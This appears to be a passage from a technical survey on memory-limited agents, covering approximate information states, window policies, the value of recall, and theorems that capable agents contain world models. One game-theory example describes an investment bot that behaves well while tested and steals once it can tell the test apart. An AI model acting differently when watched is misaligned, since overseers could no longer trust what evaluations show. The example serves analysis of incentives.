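An agent can instead keep an imperfect summary of its whole history. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, develop a theory of such summaries by relaxing the two conditions for an information state. The agent has a summary $z_t$ and a simplified model, which consists of a reward $\hat r(z,a)$ and probabilities $\hat P(z' \mid z,a)$ for the next summary. Together they form an approximate information state if, for every history and action,

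$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t,a_t] - \hat r(z_t,a_t)\,\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d\big(\mathbb{P}(z_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t),\; \hat P(\cdot \mid z_t,a_t)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between probability distributions.

The agent solves the Bellman equation of the simplified model, which gives it a value $\hat V(z)$ for each summary, and always takes a maximising action. Sinha and Mahajan give the bound on how far this policy falls short of the best general policy:

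$$J^* - J \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big[\,\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(\hat V)\,\big].$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the error in predicting the next reward.
- $\delta$ is the error in predicting the next summary.
- $\rho(\hat V)$ converts the second error into reward. If every summary has the same value, it does no harm to predict the wrong one. When $d$ adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, $\rho(\hat V)$ is half the gap between the highest and the lowest value.
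- $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the agent can make these errors again at every step.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two errors that have the same bound. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the true best value after a history and the value $\hat V$ of its summary. Looking one step ahead gives $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma\delta\rho(\hat V) + \gamma D$, so $D \le (\varepsilon + \gamma\delta\rho(\hat V))/(1-\gamma)$. The same argument bounds the difference between $\hat V$ and what the agent's policy earns. In the worst case, $\hat V$ is below the true best value and above what the agent's policy earns, so the loss is the sum of the two differences.

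Suppose the cart's load falls off with probability 0.01 on each move, but in the cart's model loads never fall. When the cart turns right in the middle after visiting the left end, the model's expected reward is 1 and the true average is $0.99^2$, or about 0.98, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.02. The summary (position plus one bit for the last end visited) predicts its own next value perfectly, so $\delta = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 0.4, but the actual loss is zero because round trips are still the best policy.

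For a cart that keeps only its position, the best single guess for the reward in the middle is ½, so $\varepsilon$ is ½ and the bound is 10. No policy for this cart earns more than 2.62, so the bound is useless here. The same calculation applies to the cart that learned by Q-learning, since the imaginary MDP that Q-learning converges to is also a simplified model of this kind.

The bound has been more useful as a training target. Sinha and Mahajan describe programs that train a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at each step, to keep $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ small alongside its main task. Adding this objective significantly improved performance in the larger environments of MiniGrid, a benchmark of small grid worlds, but made no measurable difference to a method that could already use the hidden state during training.

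### Remembering only the last steps

A common summary is a sliding window of recent observations and actions. A window works well when old observations carry little information about the environment's current state, but it can fail badly when an early observation matters much later.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, make this precise with two assumptions. Whatever the agent does, each of the $S$ hidden states follows any given state with probability at least $\alpha$. In every hidden state, each observation has probability at least $\beta$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the loss from using only the last $m$ observations and the actions between them is then at most

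$$\frac{4\,(1 - S\alpha\beta)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the previous one. The reward in their model depends only on the current observation and action, so $\varepsilon = 0$. Each step added to the window shrinks $\delta$ by a constant factor. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeating the error and the other from the range of possible values.

Take two hidden states and two observations, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the two kinds of memory need these lengths:

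| Discount factor | First steps (truncation) | Last steps (window) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 757 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 | 47 |

The truncation figure at 0.9 is higher than before because rewards can now be negative, which doubles the possible loss. A patient agent needs a far longer record if it stores the beginning of its history, but only a slightly longer one if it stores the end.

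Even the shortest window in the table has too many possible histories to list. If there are also two actions, 23 observations and 22 actions can occur in $2^{45}$ combinations, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. Jordan and Kamgarpour also study how to learn such a policy from one long run of random actions, but their guarantee requires a run whose length grows exponentially with the length of the window.

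The assumptions are strong, and they are sufficient but not necessary. The cart's moves are certain, so $\alpha = 0$ and the bound does not shrink as the window grows, yet a window of two observations is enough for perfect round trips. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) claims the first rigorous proof that finite-window policies are nearly optimal, with an explicit convergence rate in the window length. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) proves that the error decays exponentially with window length under weaker conditions, which also cover continuous state spaces.

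### Merging histories that a controller cannot tell apart

The bounds so far start from a summary and ask how much it loses against general policies. Nixon starts from a class of controllers and asks how much of the environment one can leave out without affecting them. For a task of $T$ steps, the construction is:

1. Choose a class of controllers, such as all clock-aware controllers with at most $m$ nodes.
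2. Take two histories of the same length. For each controller, compute the probabilities of all later observation sequences after one history and after the other.
3. Measure how far apart these two distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to the observations that turns one distribution into the other. The distance between the histories is the largest value over all controllers in the class.
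4. Merge histories into groups in which every pair is at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
5. Use the groups as the states of a smaller model, averaging the beliefs within each group.

Every controller in the class then has nearly the same value in both models:

$$\big|V_{\text{original}} - V_{\text{merged}}\big| \le L_R \cdot T \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Here $L_R$ bounds how much the expected reward can differ between two histories per unit of distance. Each step adds an error of at most $L_R\,\varepsilon$, so the total error over $T$ steps is at most $T L_R\,\varepsilon$. The best controller in the merged model, when run in the original model, falls short of the best in the class by at most twice this total.

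With $\varepsilon = 0$, the construction merges histories only when no controller in the class can tell them apart by later observations. Nixon proves that the resulting model is the unique smallest of its kind that gives every controller in the class the same observation probabilities. For clock-aware controllers, the model also preserves the exact value of any objective that depends only on the record of observations and actions, such as a penalty for each use of a motor.

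Merging histories that have the same future can give the wrong value when the reward depends on the hidden state. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once and goes dark, and the agent must name the colour at the next step. The future looks the same after either flash, so the construction merges the two histories. If we score the agent by comparing its answer with the recorded flash, the merged model gives the right value, because it still produces the same records. But if the reward depends on a hidden variable for the colour, the merged state gives each colour probability ½, so any answer is worth ½ in the merged model. A controller with one bit of memory actually earns 1. No finite $L_R$ exists in this case.

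A milder version of this problem affects Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening gives a reward of −1 and an unreliable hint, opening the safe door gives 10, and opening the other gives −100. The reward depends on where the tiger is, and Nixon uses the full range of rewards, 110, for $L_R$. Over ten steps, merging at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives an error bound of 110, although an agent can limit its losses to 10 by listening at every step. Nixon calls the bound vacuous for this reward.

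In every case the exact experiments tested, including Tiger with its usual reward, the best plan in the merged model was also best in the original. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the controllers had one node in Moore form and so ignored their observations. The best such plan for Tiger is to keep listening.

Merging also saved no time there. For ten-step Tiger, it reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 groups, but planning with an observation-based score took about 1,200 seconds with the merged model and 1.1 seconds with the original. Looser merging did better in RockSample, a rock-collecting problem with 257 states, where Nixon reports that planning became 15 times faster with no loss of value. That figure is meant to include the time spent merging, but it probably leaves out the time spent computing the distances. Nixon elsewhere gives 0.48 seconds for that step in a shorter version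 of the task, while planning with the original model took only 0.092 seconds.

A smaller class of controllers can distinguish fewer histories. For ten-step Tiger, deterministic stationary controllers need 56 groups of histories instead of 1,024. One can also use this coarser model for clock-aware controllers by adding to $\varepsilon$ the largest difference between the distances under the two classes. Nixon measured this difference at 3.5, which adds 35 to the error bound even with $L_R = 1$. The best observation score in that experiment was 5.

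### The value of recall

Game theorists measure the gap by how much an agent would gain if it stopped forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff with the agent's actual memory. Payoffs can't be negative, and perfect recall restores only what the agent once knew. In one of the paper's examples, the best payoff is 2/3 for the forgetful agent and 3/2 with perfect recall, so the value of recall is 9/4. The best payoff would rise to 2 if the agent could also see a chance event that it never observed, but the value of recall excludes that gain.

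The absent-minded driver has an expected payoff of 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it, a ratio of 3. This ratio depends on where we set zero on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves his choices unchanged but lowers the ratio to about 1.24.

When there is only one player, Berker and colleagues attribute the whole loss in value to absent-mindedness and chance. If neither is present, the best plan follows a single known path on which the agent meets each situation at most once. The agent can therefore assign the right action to each situation in advance and doesn't need memory.

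One way to bound the effect of absent-mindedness is to have the agent aim for one outcome and randomise between actions in the proportions that the path to that outcome requires. The driver gets home by continuing once and exiting once, so he should toss a fair coin at each exit, which gets him home with probability ¼. Without chance events, the value of recall is at most 1 divided by the probability of reaching the best outcome this way, or 4 for the driver.

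The bound is exact for Lenny, a player who must choose left $n/2$ times and then right $n/2$ times, but forgets everything after each move. With perfect recall he would earn 1. Without it he can't do better than toss a fair coin each time, so he succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ and the value of recall is $2^n$, or 1,024 for ten moves. He could still earn 1 without recall if he had a clock.

Chance creates a gap when the agent forgets what it has observed. Another player, Dory, sees one of $n$ equally likely signals and must repeat it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. She earns 1 with perfect recall and $1/n$ without it. In general, this gap is at most a branching factor, here $n$, that counts the possible chance outcomes along the agent's path. When both sources are present, the two bounds multiply.

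*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bound for chance with an exact formula for the largest possible ratio over all payoffs in problems without absent-mindedness. The formula uses a graph for each policy with perfect recall. The graph has a point for each outcome the policy can reach, and a line joins two points if their outcomes require different actions in situations that the forgetful agent can't tell apart. A forgetful policy without coin flips can't take the actions needed for both outcomes in a joined pair, and coin flips don't help here. The graph's fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight its points can have if no set of unjoined points has a total weight above 1. The value of recall is the highest fractional chromatic number over all policies with perfect recall.

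Their smallest example with a fractional answer amounts to this puzzle. Five people sit around a table, and each pair of neighbours disagrees about one yes-or-no question. The agent meets one of the five at random and is told which one. It must then answer that person's two questions, and it earns 1 if the person agrees with both answers. With perfect recall, the agent always succeeds.

An agent that forgets whom it is with must give each question the same answer every time, which satisfies only one of the two neighbours. It therefore satisfies at most two of the five people and earns 2/5. The value of recall is 5/2. A weight of ½ on each person also gives 5/2, while the 2024 bound gives 5.

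Computing the exact value is hard, since even deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This puts the decision problem outside NP unless NP = $\Sigma_2^p$. Choosing what to remember is also hard. Berker and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a designer can restore only a limited number of the distinctions an agent has forgotten, picking the best set is NP-hard, even if the designer can instantly find out the best payoff for any choice.

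More memory never lowers the best payoff a single player can get, but with several players it can leave everyone worse off. In one game, Alice can test an investment bot before trusting it with her money. A bot that can't tell the test from the real investment does best to behave well in both, since cheating would probably get it caught during the test. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. A bot with perfect recall can tell the two apart, so it would behave well during the test and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off.

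## When an agent's policy reveals a model of its environment

The bounds on lost value take the environment as known and limit how well an agent can do in it. Richens and colleagues instead start from an agent that does well and recover the environment from its choices. They prove that any agent good enough at enough goals has a world model in its policy, meaning an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next.

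### Sequential goals and the failure rate

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The paper uses goals instead of rewards. A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to complete in order, and its depth $n$ is the length of the list. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with "or" and has the depth of the longest. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

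The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy $\pi$. It has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of at most that depth,

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible chance of reaching some goal is 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must reach it with probability at least 0.72.

Richens and colleagues call such an agent bounded, though its memory can be unlimited. The maximum on the right runs over all general policies, so the definition compares an agent with limited memory to agents that remember their full history.

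### One query, with numbers

Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7 at each push. The robot can always get back to the closed door and try again. To recover the 0.7 from the robot's choices, we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- step right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

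In its first step, the robot only announces which alternative it has chosen. After that, it cannot influence the count. It has no deadline and can always return to the door, so the best chance for each alternative is a binomial probability that depends on nothing in the environment except the 0.7.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first step | Steps allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
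|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left | Left |

We ask the question for each $k$ from 0 up and note where the robot first steps left. An optimal robot first steps left at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may first step left at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

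Each push takes two sub-goals (be at the closed door and push it, then get the required result), and the first step takes one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general, for a transition with true probability $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, this allows an error of 0.145 when $\delta = 0$ and 0.205 when $\delta = 0.5$. With 1,000 pushes instead of ten, the allowed error for $\delta = 0.5$ falls to about 0.02. The square root comes from the binomial distribution. The number of openings in $N$ pushes typically varies by about $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, and a careless robot's switching point can be only a limited number of such widths from the average. For small $\delta$ and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$.

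Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the error goes to zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same as goals get deeper. At any given depth, though, the model may miss rare transitions. With 1,000 tries and $\delta = 0.5$, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.001 is 0.0014, so the agent need not distinguish that transition from an impossible one.

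The procedure uses only the agent's actions, not its internal workings. It does not establish whether the agent plans with the model. A large table of correct answers to such questions would pass, because the answers jointly determine the probabilities.

### Immediate goals reveal almost nothing

Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem's requirement of a depth above 1 is necessary. If an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", any choices it makes are consistent with an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is optimal in such an environment, and any given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1, so the agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability.

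The policy still allows comparisons. If the robot wants the door open and pushes it rather than kicking it, pushing is at least as likely to work. But the chances of success could be 0.9 for pushing and 0.1 for kicking, or 0.5 for each. The sequential goals provide a scale for measuring these chances, because the robot has to compare the same event with a series of thresholds.

### What the premise demands of each policy class

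The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth $n$, but small policy classes can violate this assumption at depth 2. One example is an agent that starts in the middle of a line of three cells and must reach the left end, then the right end.

A deterministic stationary policy always makes the same move from the middle cell, so it visits only one of the ends. Its chance of success is 0, while the best policy's is 1, so its failure rate is 1. A controller with two nodes, "go left" and "go right", switches nodes at the left end and finishes in three steps. A random walk that flips a fair coin in the middle and moves inwards from the ends is also certain to succeed eventually, and takes seven steps on average. Because the definition sets no deadline, the random walk counts as optimal. With only three steps, it would succeed one time in four.

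Two nodes also become too few as the goals get longer. Suppose a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Then every sequence of 13 moves traces a different path through the three cells, which makes 8,192 paths, and a list of 13 "next" sub-goals can specify any one of them. There are only 4,096 deterministic Mealy machines with two nodes, three observations and two actions, so there are at least 4,096 paths that none of these machines can follow, even if we choose a new machine for each goal.

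By the same counting argument, a deterministic controller of any fixed size fails at some depth. A clock-aware controller needs only one node here, since it can store a move for each step. In other environments, $n$ nodes are enough for any single sequence of $n$ sub-goals, because the agent only has to track how many it has completed.

Taken literally, the premise requires more and more memory as the depth grows. The proof needs much less because it uses only the either-or questions about one transition at a time. After the first step, the best policy for these questions is stationary, with the agent heading for the door and pushing whenever it is there. The agent needs to remember only whether the first step has passed, so a robot with two nodes can answer all the questions perfectly, including those with a million pushes. The model is in the rules that link goals to first steps, and the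 memory that changes while the robot runs can stay at one bit.

A deterministic stationary robot doesn't have even one bit of memory. If it starts at the door, it can't step aside the first time and push the next time, so it can't achieve either alternative. Its failure rate against all general policies is 1, and the theorem doesn't apply. Its failure rate against its own class would be 0 whichever way it steps, because every policy in the class scores zero, so we could infer nothing from its step. The conclusion therefore depends on the comparator class as well as on the size of $\delta$.

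In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent satisfies the premise at every depth. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, every non-optimal deterministic stationary policy exceeds that rate on some deep enough goal. The proof constructs such a goal by repeating one on which the agent does worse than the best policy, with a return to the start between repetitions. If the agent's chance of success is 90% of the best policy's each time, its chance of completing seven repetitions is less than half of the best policy's.

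This proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it handled the original goal, but a goal-conditioned agent may follow a different policy for the longer goal. The claim also doesn't extend to agents with memory, although Lu and colleagues later state it for any non-optimal agent. An agent that is optimal for every goal but one, and achieves that one with 90% of the maximum possible probability, has a failure rate of 0.1 at every depth.

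Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. The robot now chooses between exactly $r$ openings and exactly $r+1$. For the door and ten pushes, an optimal robot first prefers the smaller number at $r = 7$, which gives an estimate of $7.5/11 = 0.68$. With $N$ tries and $\delta$ below ½, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

This is 0.045 for ten pushes and $\delta = 0$, compared with 0.145 for the original method. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries. At $\delta = 0.1$ it stays at 0.026 for the door, because with many tries neighbouring counts are almost equally likely and a slightly careless robot can choose either over a wide range. The certificate also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input, so auditors can use it to check an agent only on transitions they already know.

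### Coin flips and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent that observes the state. Santiago Cifuentes removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that flips coins may step left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, so it has no single switching point. Cifuentes uses the last threshold at which stepping right is at least as likely as stepping left. With $N$ tries, the error is at most

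$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

The error again falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but only if $\delta$ is below ½. Exactly one of the two alternatives will come true, so a robot that ignores the question and flips a fair coin for its first step succeeds with probability ½. No policy can succeed with probability above 1, so this robot's failure rate is at most ½ on every such question, even though it knows nothing about the door. For the door with 1,000 pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, the error bound is 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a deterministic agent.

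Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when states are hidden, whatever the agent observes. After announcing its choice, the agent can act at random. It will eventually take the right action in the right state as often as the goal requires, and each time the result has the same probability $p$. The agent doesn't need its observations for this. It only needs to know, before it starts, which alternative is more likely.

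The agent may reach the goal without being able to tell that it has. Its success also depends on unlimited time. For example, random moves will eventually open a lock with 20 binary digits that resets after any wrong one, but they take about two million steps on average. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if reaching the goal later counts for less.

The result also requires goals to be stated in terms of the true hidden states. If all states look the same, a goal stated in terms of observations is either certain or impossible, whatever the transition probabilities are. An agent can therefore be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the transition probabilities.

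The cart with the unreliable load is a less extreme case. If it observes only its position, no goal about positions depends on how often the load falls off, so its policy for these goals can't reveal that rate. A goal such as "lose the load on at most three of ten trips" would reveal it, but the cart could never check whether it had succeeded. Cifuentes's paper leaves open which transitions one can recover from goals about observations.

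### Goals with only two alternatives

The either-or question about the door is much longer in the formal language of goals than in English. Each possible pattern of successes and failures over ten pushes is a separate sequence, so the goal joins $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences with "or". Cifuentes calls the number of sequences the goal's width and shows that width two is enough for deterministic agents.

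The new questions compare streaks. For instance, the robot can step left and then need the door to open ten times in a row, or step right and then need it to fail to open $r$ times in a row. The probability of ten openings is $0.7^{10} = 0.028$, compared with 0.09 for two failures and 0.027 for three. An optimal robot therefore steps right when $r = 2$ and left when $r = 3$. From these two choices we can infer that the door opens with a probability between 0.698 and 0.755.

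As the streaks get longer, the error falls as $\log n / n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem covers both optimal agents and agents with a fixed $\delta$ below ½, though the latter need goals about three times as deep. Suboptimal choices add less error here because each extra failure multiplies the probability by 0.3. A robot that is allowed to be wrong by a factor of two can therefore misjudge the matching streak by only about one failure, however long the streaks are.

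The drawback is that the goals become nearly impossible to achieve. A streak of 100 openings has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, so no one could measure the agent's failure rate by watching it try. An agent that treats all such probabilities as zero would violate the premise but perform no noticeably worse in practice. With the original questions, one of the two alternatives always has a probability of at least ½.

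### Good on average

A worst-case failure rate is a demanding standard, since one badly handled goal is enough to spoil it. Richens and colleagues therefore also tested agents that were good only on average. They generated one random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered useful models:

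| Training steps | Average error, goal depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training helped throughout, but deeper questions soon stopped helping. These agents planned with a model estimated from their training data, so it isn't surprising that the procedure found one. Deeper questions can measure that model more finely, but they can't correct its mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

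*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theorem for agents that may choose at random, using the regret $\bar\delta$ averaged over all transitions and all thresholds $k$. The basic step is to calculate how much regret wrong choices produce. In the door question with $k = 6$, the alternatives have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so a robot that picks the less likely one a third of the time has a regret of $\tfrac13 \times 0.30/0.65$, or 0.15. At $k = 3$, where "more than $k$" is almost certain, the same error rate gives a regret of 0.33. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong when one alternative is much more likely than the other.

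The resulting bound has a constant that one can choose. With one convenient choice, the average error over all transitions is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt N} + 1.5\,\bar\delta + O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

The regret term doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, and no other method could remove it entirely, because an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about some transitions. If it knows nothing about 5% of them and answers perfectly on the rest, its average regret is at most 0.05 at any depth, but its policy contains no information about that 5%.

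A low average regret $\bar\delta$ is informative only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. For each state and action, the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so with 1,000 states they average 0.001. An agent that always bets on "at most $k$", as if every transition were impossible, is wrong only for thresholds below the typical count, so with many tries its average regret is about 0.001. The theorem holds for this agent, but the model it yields gives every transition a probability of zero.

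Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities are not enough to answer some causal questions. If a push and a kick each open the door half the time, we can't work out from those probabilities whether a kick would have worked on an occasion when a push failed.

### Resets when the state is hidden

Nayebi explains that when states are hidden and goals are about observations, an agent's chance of success is a mixture over the states it might be in, and different environments can produce the same mixtures. The original questions also require repeated tries from the same state, but an agent that can't see the state can't tell when it has returned to it. Nayebi's further theorems replace the state with predictions and derive what such an agent must remember.

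Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, address partial observability by assuming that the environment can be reset. After a reset, the agent can go through the same observations and actions again, so its history plays the role that the visible state plays in a fully observed environment. They prove that the policy of any agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals then contains a predictive model of its observations. This model predicts what the agent will see but need not identify the hidden states behind it.

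Recreating an exact history can take a very long time. If each observation has two equally likely values, a particular sequence of ten comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each further observation doubles the number of attempts. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief state. This adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

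### Recovering the model from values

Many agents store more than a choice of action. An agent trained by Q-learning has a number $Q_g(s,a)$ for each goal $g$, which estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to recover the environment from these numbers. If the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, the values satisfy

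$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\,\big].$$

Whereas Q-learning takes the transition probabilities as given by experience and solves for the values, Letcher and colleagues treat the values, rewards and policy as known and solve for the probabilities. For each state and action, each goal gives one linear equation whose unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states.

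In an environment with chance events, having as many goals as states is enough to recover a model of the environment for almost every choice of rewards. If each action has at most $N$ possible results and we know which they are, $N-1$ goals are enough. In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards, since we only need to find the next state whose value matches.

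"Almost every" excludes some natural goals. On the line of three cells, suppose the only reward is for being in the middle and the agent heads there from both ends. The two ends then have the same value, so we can't tell from the values whether "left" leads from the middle to the left end or the right one. Adding a small random bonus to each cell's reward almost surely breaks the tie. We may still need several goals. With four or more states, there are environments that we can't identify from any single reward function, even if we know its values for every policy and every discount factor.

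This method works even when the agent's goals are immediate. For example, an agent could have one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at the next step and no reward after that. The value of an action under each goal is then the probability that the action leads to that state, so the values contain the entire model. But the agent's actions under the same goals don't bound any single probability, because an action shows only which value is highest.

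If the values contain errors, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most a constant multiple of the error in the values. In experiments, the errors were well below this bound. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a given speed, although the agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

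A second experiment makes it less certain that the method recovers the agent's own model. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents on a task in which a car must climb a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different goals can have nearly the same model. But the two models also share most of their errors, and some of those errors could come from the extraction method.

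The method needs access to the agent's values and rewards, while Richens and colleagues need only its actions. The method also doesn't cover hidden states or agents that don't learn such values.

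## What good performance implies about a limited memory

Richens and colleagues recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices, and their method works regardless of what machine makes those choices. It is harder to infer anything about the machine itself, such as how it is built or which histories its memory must distinguish.

### The agent structure problem

The broadest version of this question is the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system behaving like an agent probably also has the internal structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Alex Altair later worked on formalizing it.

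John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes a theorem he would like to see. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a search process and a world model. The search process is a part that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and has no other contact with the rest of the system. The world model is another such part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Thomas Kwa offered \$5,000 for a proof.

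Dovetail argues that either proving or disproving the conjecture would be useful for AI safety. If it is true, we could judge how agent-like a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems could perform well in many environments without the structure thought to make agents dangerous.

### One policy, many machines

A general policy is only a function of the history, so it has no internal parts to reason about. The cart's round trips could come from a controller with two nodes or from a program that tracks the load and solves the Bellman equation again at every step. Both machines have the same policy, so no theorem that uses only the policy can distinguish them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the minimum number of nodes needed, but a larger machine with the same behaviour can have almost any design. Wentworth therefore gives no credit to results that show only that a system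 acts as if it had a world model.

A reader's reply to Wentworth's post describes a planner that mixes modelling and planning. It starts with some plan and repeats three steps: sample several possible world models, score each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjust the plan slightly for each model in proportion to its score. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out its beliefs and then plans, but it never stores its overall beliefs in memory. The planner still uses individual models briefly, so this is an objection to the idea that modelling and planning must be separate parts, more than to the idea that an agent needs models.

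A lookup table, a more extreme case, lists an action for each of finitely many inputs, where an input is a history together with a goal, and returns one default action for everything else. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post written during a Dovetail fellowship, notes that in any finite environment, some finite table comes arbitrarily close to the best performance. So no level of performance in one such environment can rule out a table. This holds only for goals that are settled in finite time, because no finite table can achieve a goal such as "keep visiting both ends forever".

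### Performance that keeps growing

The post's way round the problem is to let the environment grow. It considers an endless series of finite MDPs without rewards, each containing all the states, transitions and goals of the one before. A starting state and a goal together form an initial condition. If $C_n$ is the set of initial conditions in the $n$th environment, a policy's performance there is the sum of its chances of success:

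$$\text{perf}_n(\pi) = \sum_{c \in C_n} P(\text{success} \mid c, \pi).$$

The policy's robustness is the rate at which this sum grows with $n$, ignoring constant factors.

Suppose the cart starts in the middle of its line, and goal $k$ is to go to the left end and come back $k$ times. The line stays the same, but the $n$th environment has goals 1 to $n$. The proof also covers series like this, in which only the number of goals increases. A cart that always moves left never comes back, and one that always moves right never reaches the left end, so both score 0. A table can cover the first 100 goals with 5,050 entries if its default action supplies half of the moves, but it still scores 100 no matter how many more goals are added. A cart that alternates between left and right scores $n$.

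The general argument has five steps:

1. Every input includes the initial condition, so a finite table covers only some finite number $m$ of initial conditions. These add at most $m$ to the table's performance.
2. Under any other initial condition the table returns its default action $d$ at every step. Its total performance is therefore at most $m + \text{perf}_n(\pi_d)$, where $\pi_d$ is the policy that always takes action $d$.
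3. If a policy's performance grows without limit, and faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, the policy isn't a lookup table.
4. Whichever action we pick, such a policy must then take a different action on infinitely many inputs. There are only finitely many actions, so at least two of them each have infinitely many inputs.
5. Suppose a finite automaton runs the policy. It reads the input as a string of letters from a finite alphabet, and its final state determines the action. For each of the two actions, some input is longer than the number of states, so the automaton revisits a state on the way to that action. In other words, it goes round a loop.

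The automaton for a lookup table is a tree that ends in a default state, which returns to itself on every further letter. Only one action comes after a loop. The more robust automaton has at least two such actions, so, according to the post, it must contain two distinct "classifying" cycles.

These cycles can be the same loop. Once the alternating cart has read past the goal, it needs only two states and switches between them at every step. The post counts this single loop twice because its two states have different actions.

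### How little the loops imply

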